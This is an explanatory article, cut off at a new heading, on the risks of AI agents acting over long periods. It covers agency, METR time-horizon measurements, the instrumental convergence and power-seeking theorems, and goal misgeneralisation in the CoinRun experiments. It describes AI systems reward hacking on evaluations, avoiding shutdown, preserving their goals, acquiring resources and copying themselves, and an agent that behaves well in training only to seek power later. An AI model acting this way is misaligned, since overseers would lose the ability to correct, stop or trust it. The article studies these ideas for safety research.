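# The dangers of AI agents that act over time: misread goals, unsupervised action, proxy optimisation and self-copying

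## What it means for an AI system to pursue a goal over time

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same sort of program that answers questions in a chatbot. Developers add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory and lets it use tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment form. A chatbot stops once it has produced an answer, but an agent receives the result of each action as new input and chooses again, and may continue for hours.

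Suppose someone tells an agent to move a dentist's appointment to the following week. The agent opens the person's calendar and finds Tuesday and Thursday afternoon free. It opens the clinic's booking page and sees that Tuesday is full. It picks Thursday at three, submits the form and reads the response. If the booking is confirmed, the agent cancels the old appointment and stops. If there is an error, it tries another slot. Nobody told it to check the calendar first, or what to do if Tuesday was full. Each pass through observing, deciding, acting and observing the result is one turn of the agent loop.

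The instruction is the sentence that the person typed. The reward is a number used earlier, when the developer trained the system. In reinforcement learning, a common method for building agents, a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. A developer might have given one point whenever a booking page showed a confirmation. The goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour steers towards in the situations it meets. That may be the outcome the person had in mind, or it may be only that a confirmation appears. The two would look identical until a clinic's website confirmed an appointment with the wrong dentist. People can read the instruction and the reward directly, but they have to infer the goal from what the system does.

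### Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers in fields from cybernetics to philosophy have argued since the 1940s over what makes something an agent. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 67 systems available at the end of 2024, noted that the field still has no widely accepted definition. They borrowed a scheme from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who treat agency as something that a system has more or less of. Agency in this sense is the degree to which a system works towards a goal over many steps, without directions on how to do it and without a human between it and the effects. Four characteristics raise it, especially in combination:

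- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal when people give it no concrete account of how to get there.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach a long way ahead.

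Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, clicks on results, reads papers, follows up bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, as OpenAI's WebGPT could already do to some extent when they wrote. The user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant but also loses the chance to do so, and it is this loss that matters for safety.

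Directness can remove the need for a person to act before harm occurs. A chatbot that writes malicious code usually does damage only when a person runs it, as Casper and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can break into a website itself. Underspecification has an older parallel in economics, where principal-agent theory deals with a principal, such as an employer, who delegates work to an agent with different incentives and information. The employer saves effort by not spelling out each step, and so cannot be sure how the agent will do the work.

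Chan and colleagues separate agency from autonomy, which one textbook defines as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. They conclude that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because the robots run for months but act only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. On their own graded scheme, it would be more consistent to say that the robots have very little agency, since a welding arm does act on the world directly. The distinction is still useful because a machine that repeats a fixed sequence can run unattended for a year without doing anything its engineers did not plan, while nobody can promise that of a system that works out its own steps.

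*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a different sort of criterion, under which a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently. A booking agent passes if, after training on clinic websites that treated every submitted form as a cancellation, it would not submit forms to make appointments. A painting robot on a fixed programme fails, because it would make the same strokes if its nozzle sprayed water. The test does not require anyone to settle whether a system has intentions. It does require a judgement about how the system would behave in a hypothetical world, which is easy for a painting robot and hard for a language model with billions of learned numbers. The test also ignores how much harm a system could do. A program that learned chess by playing would pass, because it would have learned other moves under other rules,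 yet it can only move pieces. The four characteristics are therefore a better guide to potential harm.

### What duration adds

The simplest effect of a long task is that small error rates compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps correctly is then *p*ⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time, and its chance of success falls below 50% at the 69th step. With 99.9% reliability, it falls below 50% at roughly the 693rd step.

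Real agents break both assumptions, because they often recover from errors and their errors are not independent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, shows that errors are not independent. It describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that attempted tasks which take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed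 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Whether GPT-5 finished one of these tasks therefore depended much more on the task than on luck. The formula *p*ⁿ shows why long chains of steps are risky, but it should not be used to forecast how often an agent will succeed.

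The formula fits better when errors can't be undone. An agent can rewrite a bad paragraph, but it may be unable to recover a deleted file or a payment. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible error, an agent that takes 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of making at least one, however good it is at recovering from other errors.

An agent's earlier actions also change the situations it faces later. If the booking agent cancels the old appointment first and someone else then takes the Thursday slot, the person has no appointment, and the agent must deal with a problem it created. Chan and colleagues cite research on a subtler case, in which simple predictive algorithms, depending on how developers train them, may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. The word "horizon" covers both how far ahead a system is made to seek results and how long it works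 on one task. As the first kind of horizon lengthens, training can favour actions that are useless now but helpful later. This is when the thesis of instrumental convergence starts to apply. It holds that a few intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, serve almost any final goal.

Human oversight means that people can see what a system is doing and can correct or stop it in time, and it takes more work with every hour the system is active. OpenAI publishes figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents. According to a Russian press report on those figures, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day by October 2026, up from 0.5. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher who wanted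 to follow all of this work would have about 46 hours of activity to read for each working day.

A person does not need to read all of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, so a person may reasonably glance at the result and move on. But the estimate is only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so someone has to identify which attempts succeeded. The obvious ways to reduce that work are to check only the final product, which leaves the steps in between unseen, or to have another agent do the checking, which adds one more system whose work a person has not read.

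### How long agents now work

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which people often misread. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives agents the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to their success rates. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating short tasks also doesn't make a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

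On this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about four minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its upper limit. Choices about analysis matter more when fewer tasks are hard enough to test a model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

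The newest figures also depend on how METR counts cheating. Some runs pass by reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR searches for suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. A model that cheats often will have a longer horizon if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures. Few tasks remain near the top of the range, so a handful of these decisions could change the estimate considerably there.

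On 20 November 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other new models at tasks that take a person about one working week, a length that doubles about every 3.6 months. He adds that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the older ones. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its own use, which no program can mark automatically, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

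Results from ordinary work are lower still. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. On OpenAI's own tasks, then, agents succeed half the time only when the work would take a person a few hours at most, far short of a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam uses a stricter threshold of 80% success and finds that agents reach it on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models are 41 times higher than his figure for Google and 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI.

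Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's human testers lack an employee's background knowledge, so they take longer, up to ten times longer by Naam's estimate. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times, and Naam is probably right that tidy, self-contained tasks make the models look more capable than they are. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related complaint that success half the time is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability.

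Both objections count heavily against forecasts that AI will soon do whole jobs unaided, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that agents are dangerous. An unreliable agent with a company's passwords is hardly safer than a reliable one, because even an agent that fails at a long task acts throughout the attempt, with whatever access its users gave it.

### Who answers for what an agent does

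Some critics reject talk of machine agency. One group calls AI agency a myth that hides the people who design, sell and run these systems, and the often badly paid workers whose labour goes into them. Others hold that designers control a computer system's behaviour, so calling the system an agent gives the designers an excuse. The critics worry that a company whose software wipes a customer's records will blame the AI.

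Chan and colleagues share the concern about hidden responsibility but draw the opposite conclusion. They use "agency" to describe a system's behaviour, without making any claim about its consciousness or moral standing, and they hold that people remain responsible whatever the system does. The law already separates agency from responsibility when it makes an employer liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They would also examine commercial pressure and company culture, not only the individual developer. And they think that denying machines can have agency is itself harmful, because people who believe this will not recognise when they are handing over their own.

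The reply is logically sound, but there is little evidence on whether the public keeps the two ideas apart. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents tended to hold developers, not AI systems, morally responsible, but the robots in it were fictional. The comparison with employment is also weak in one respect, because negligence usually depends on what the employer could have foreseen, and it is harder to foresee what a system will do when it finds its own way to a goal. That is a reason to study what agents do before anyone relies on them, and four hazards stand out. An agent may pursue the wrong goal, because training gave it one that resembled the intended goal or because it misread an instruction. It may act while nobody is watching and complete the damage before a person can step in. It may optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity such as viewing time that stands in for what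 people want, and increase that quantity at their expense. It may also copy itself to other computers, so that switching off the original no longer stops it.

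## Why agents with different goals may want the same things

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with something else. For the agent that moves a dentist's appointment, the confirmed appointment is the final goal and access to the calendar is instrumental. An agent that runs a warehouse has a different final goal, but it also needs its tools, and neither agent can get anything done once someone switches it off. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with different final goals will generally share some instrumental goals, including staying in operation, gaining resources and stopping people from changing their goals. If this is right, people can predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goal, and giving it a harmless goal does not make it safe.

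### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. He predicted that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety (quoted in Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*). It would do this without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and can search more moves with more computing power. Omohundro listed six drives: to self-improve, to be rational, to preserve the utility function (the numerical measure of what counts as success), to prevent counterfeit utility (registering success without achieving it), to self-protect, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He wrote that these tendencies "will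 be present unless explicitly counteracted", which implies that designers might be able to remove them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. On his definition, an instrumental goal is convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and he named five:

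- Self-preservation: an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged: if someone turns an agent that makes paperclips into one that destroys them, there will be fewer paperclips, so the agent's present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning gets more out of the same evidence and so leads to better choices.
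- Technological perfection: better technology produces more of whatever the agent is after from the same materials.
- Resource acquisition: money, energy and computing power help with almost any project.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have any final goal, so we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to care about people. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom thought that even this system would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. People could be among those threats, and their bodies contain matter the system could use.

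Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned these ideas into a longer argument, treating most of Bostrom's goals as forms of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its six premises. They concern the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
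2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people want, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the fourth premise directly, since power helps with most goals. It also supports the third, because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help with. One objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and machines have no such history. Carlsmith replies that his argument depends on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. He takes more seriously another version of the objection, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can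 deliberately try to create agents that don't seek power, and that this may not be very hard.

### A theorem about most goals

Examples such as the chess robot cannot show what most goals have in common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action that moves it, perhaps with some randomness, to another state. A reward function assigns each state a number, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use it as a stand-in for a highly intelligent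 agent.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, one takes a reward function *R*, finds the most discounted reward *V* that an agent could collect from *s* onwards, and averages over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *g*) = (1 − *g*)/*g* × average of [*V*(*s*, *g*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there and cannot influence it. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps the number finite as *g* approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever can expect an average reward of ½. If it can move in one step to whichever of two states has the higher reward and stay there, it can expect ⅔, and with three such states it can expect ¾. The highest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n*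 + 1), so the agent's power increases with the number of states it can choose from.

The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward only being switched off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose one branch of a choice contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, and perhaps more. For every assignment that makes the smaller branch better, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that makes the larger branch better. So for any reward function, the smaller branch is better under at most half of the assignments. "Most" in their theorems means most of these reassignments, so the theorems don't show which goals developers are likely to give a machine.

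Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can enter but never leave. They prove that for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to *g* = 1, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown, provided there are at least two other places where the agent could stay for good. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player is about to be caught on the left, going left leads to one "game over" screen, while going right leaves thousands of possible futures. Most ways of rewarding the game's states favour going right, even though few resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

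In the proof, shutdown is like any other single state where an agent could stay forever. A robot that maximises average reward also tends not to stay forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room. But it can pass through that spot and move on, whereas it cannot leave shutdown, so a robot that would get more reward on average elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

### A worked example

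Suppose an agent must choose between being switched off, which leads to one permanent outcome, and moving to a hub, from which it can reach any of three others. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways. The off outcome comes first in six of these rankings, and an agent with one of those six should accept being switched off. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best outcome is one the agent can reach from the hub, so it should move there, although none of the rankings includes a wish to survive. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same minimum of three quarters for shutdown avoidance in a small environment from the original paper.

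The hub route takes one step longer, which matters once the agent discounts the future. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the step at the hub gives no reward, the agent compares the off reward with the discount factor *g* times *M*, the highest of the other three rewards. For a given *M*, the chance that the off reward is lower than *gM* is *gM*. Since *M* averages ¾, the overall chance of preferring the hub is 0.75*g*, which is more than half only if *g* is above ⅔.

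The result depends partly on the assumption that the hub pays nothing. If the hub has a random reward of its own, like the other states, the chance is 0.5 + 0.25*g*, which never drops below half. In the table, 1/(1 − *g*) roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent looks.

| Discount factor *g* | Approximate horizon in steps | Chance of preferring the hub if it pays nothing | Chance if it has a random reward |
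|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 74.3% | 74.8% |

Either way, the incentive to keep options open grows with the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent seeks results. An agent can run for a month and still have a short horizon. The horizon matters more when preparation takes longer. If ten unrewarded steps come before the three outcomes, the chance that a goal favours the hub is 0.75*g*¹⁰, so the discount factor *g* must be above about 0.96 for most goals to favour it. Extra outcomes help only up to a point. With one unrewarded step and *g* below ½, most goals favour being switched off, however many outcomes lie beyond the hub.

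The example also counters the complaint that agents seek power by definition, because it shows that seeking power can take an agent away from the best route to its goal. The hub has a power of ¾ and the off state ½ at every discount factor, yet when the discount factor is below ⅔, most agents in the unpaid version choose the option with less power. Turner and colleagues give a case without discounting in which an action leading to a state with a power of ⅔ is twice as likely to be optimal as one leading to a state with a power of ¾.

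### What is useful and what an agent will pursue

Thorstad accepts the mathematics and denies that it supports fears of catastrophe. In his view, people who discuss convergence often run together three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- Goal Realization: several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
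- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in an existential catastrophe.

An agent with several goals can satisfy Goal Realization without Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Carlsmith's argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but almost nobody who pursues money goes on to pursue control over humanity. However, the bank example depends on Thorstad's other values, and an AI agent will have such values only if its training put them there, but the theorem does not model training.

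Thorstad's first objection to Turner and colleagues is that shutdown avoidance would explain why a dangerous agent is hard to stop, but would not show that the agent is dangerous. An agent can also gain power in their sense without harming people. For example, an agent that wants to save whales can improve its position to do so without taking anything from people. Turner and colleagues link power to harm by conjecturing that optimal agents with *g* close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone. Thorstad is right that the theorem does not establish a risk of catastrophe. But shutdown avoidance can be enough to cause smaller harms. An agent that keeps deleting the wrong files after its operator tries to stop it has defeated oversight, even if it only wants to finish its task.

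His second objection is that the theorem's result depends on how states are counted. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the worked example, if four Dreamland states replace the off state, the best of the seven outcomes lies beyond the hub in only three cases out of seven (about 43%), so the majority now favours Dreamland. Either developers can remove the danger by adding meaningless states, or a sensible agent would treat those states as all the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

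A defender of the theorem could reply that developers build agents to affect the outside world, where outcomes differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas different ways of counting sheep are much alike. This is plausible and probably explains why the hub example seems natural and Dreamland seems like a trick. But the reply depends on an assumption about what agents will care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

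Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, so shuffled versions of that goal do not affect its behaviour. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but he could not easily have ended up with those. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that their count gives every shuffle equal weight, although designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but their result does not show how hard.

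### Agents with random goals

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks and asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that is equally likely to like any possible world, and whose liking for one world gives no information about its liking for another. Sia can also have desires about its own actions. For example, an agent calculating pi might prefer not to take time off to conquer anything, even if conquest would give it more computers. Gallow proves that, in a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them brings resources.

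Biases appear when there are more than two actions or a series of decisions. If desires follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. This is because the best of several actions usually has an extreme value. An action with one sure result can be very good or very bad, but the expected value of an action that could lead to many different worlds is an average over them, so it tends to be moderate. In Gallow's example, Sia would choose among three actions with different amounts of uncertainty about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

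Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected. Suppose it can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that it is certain to take the first prize. There are then three possible outcomes, and Sia keeps its desires in two of them. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

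The last bias Gallow finds is towards actions that allow more choices later. In one of his games, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be the best, the first is the best one time in ten, so Sia waits nine times in ten. The hub example has the same structure, with the off outcome as the first prize and three more to come.

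Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. To show that having more choices can conflict with survival, he describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again, so a bias towards having more choices favours roulette. The example proves his point, but only because the safe option ends the game. Shutting down a working agent removes its later choices, so in the case that worries safety researchers, Gallow's own result points towards the agent avoiding shutdown.

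Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. The biases can also conflict. In a discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow conceded that an action which opens up more choices may also leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. An action can also be unlikely despite a clear bias towards it. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

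Clark replies that the argument for survival does not depend on randomly chosen goals tending to favour it. With any goal that takes time to achieve, an agent achieves less if it is shut down early. This applies well to agents that people give long tasks, and a random draw from all possible goals is a poor model of such an agent's goal. But Clark accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the agent will do. A stronger reason to obey could easily outweigh a slight reason to stay on.

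### How much power predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He tries to find the part of the convergence thesis that is true. He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe and says he is unsure how much weight it deserves.

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Given two options, an agent with random goals might be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other (weak convergence), more likely to choose it (strict), or almost certain to choose it (absolute).

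Which kind of convergence holds depends on what "more powerful" means. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, convergence is strict. An agent may be indifferent between the two if it wants only what the smaller set contains, but it is never worse off with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, convergence is absolute. Tarsney suggests that this could happen when an agent gains money, energy or computing power that raises its chances of success whatever its goal. Such an agent would also give something up or risk a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position, which matters more for safety than a preference between options that require no sacrifice.

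Tarsney's case for survival starts from the fact that a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. A surviving agent can usually produce the same lottery by staying idle, and it has other options too. In the hub example, this means that the agent can also reach the off outcome from the hub. Without discounting, the hub is then strictly better in three quarters of the rankings and equally good in the rest, so an agent that breaks ties with a coin toss chooses it seven times in eight. He admits that this is somewhat idealised, since an idle machine, unlike one that is switched off, still uses electricity and takes up its owner's attention.

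A larger difficulty is that real choices almost always involve trade-offs, with each option closing off something that another leaves open. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition, close to Turner's, under which a position is more powerful if it contains a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries and more. Agents then converge only weakly on the more powerful position. In his example with three prizes, going up leads to a single lottery with a ½ chance of A, ⅓ of B and ⅙ of C. Going down gives the agent a choice between two lotteries, one with a ⅓ chance of A, ½ of B and ⅙ of C, and the other with ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Down offers more options, but the additional lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it. Every agent that prefers A to B goes up and every agent that prefers B to A goes down, so the split is even.

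Tarsney then proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so knowing that power is useful often doesn't let us predict what an agent will choose. He argues that this knowledge is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, enough to bring about nearly any outcome. If he is right, the thesis is more informative about very powerful agents, which nobody could safely test, than about the limited agents people can study now.

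### Agents that people train

Turner and colleagues caution that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad's summary overstates the scope of the shutdown result. He presents it as holding at any discount factor, but Turner and colleagues prove it only for average reward. They show that power changes smoothly as the discount factor *g* approaches 1, but leave to later work the question of whether optimal behaviour does too.

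In a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli repeat the caution that trained agents need not be close to optimal for their reward. They replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its objective can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many procedures short of perfect optimisation meet this condition, and they too tend to seek power. The result drops the unrealistic assumption of optimality but is still a count across many possible objectives, so Thorstad's complaint about shuffled goals also applies to it.

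Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to the account of training he demands. They define a training-compatible goal set, the set of all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down. Finite training can't determine the value of every situation the agent will later meet, and the argument from larger sets of options can apply again wherever values remain undetermined.

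This is an improvement because it narrows the range of goals from everything imaginable to those that fit the training record. The result still requires a way to judge which of those goals are more likely. Thorstad would expect a system trained on a vast amount of human writing to learn goals closer to human values than a random draw from the set, and the proof does not rule that out. Developers can also shrink the set by including shutdown instructions in training and rewarding compliance.

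*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that such training would be enough. An agent with a misaligned goal that expects a penalty for misbehaving would behave well during training. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goal behind that behaviour, including the misaligned part. Once the agent detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. The scenario assumes that the agent already has a long-range goal and can tell training from real use. It does not explain how the goal arose, but it shows why obedience in training is weak evidence about such an agent. Clark says it is an open question whether trained frontier models represent shutdown as something to avoid at all.

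Some proposals would avoid the incentive by changing how the agent relates to its goal. Clark points out that his own argument fails for an agent that is uncertain what its goal should be. Such an agent would treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong, and it can do better by letting the person decide. This holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the person is reasonably rational. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they do not rank every pair of outcomes. The usual arguments for convergence assume a complete ranking, so they would not apply to such an agent.

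## The wrong goal learned in training: the CoinRun experiments

The arguments about power-seeking start from an agent that already has a goal and contain little about how it would acquire a bad one. A mistake in the reward is one obvious source, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when the developer rewards exactly the right thing. This can happen when two goals earn the same reward, or nearly the same, in every situation the agent meets in training. The difference shows only when the agent later meets a situation where the two goals call for different actions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as its first experimental demonstrations, using small neural networks that played simple video games.

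### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matched what they wanted. In training, though, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps and learned to finish them competently.

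The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, hit the coin by accident in 55.50%. The difference is small enough that the trained agent may only have been better at staying alive. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a player for whom the coin is invisible.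 Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence on its moves.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to learn the intended goal, and more randomisation helped further. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. A developer who has not noticed that the coin never moves has no reason to move it, and any real training set has many features that never change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the search for such features by favouring training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Those tend to be levels where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the true goal, although the method can only find them if the level generator can produce them.

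Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the agent after training. Their method used levels with moved coins, without any reward, to produce two candidate goals, and a person could then choose between them from two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, so the paper is partly an advertisement for the lead author's company, Aligned AI. Its subtitle claims to solve the problem, but an agent that misses more than a quarter of the coins falls well short of that. Still, once the method had produced the right options, a single human choice settled most of what the reward had left open.

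### Which wrong goal?

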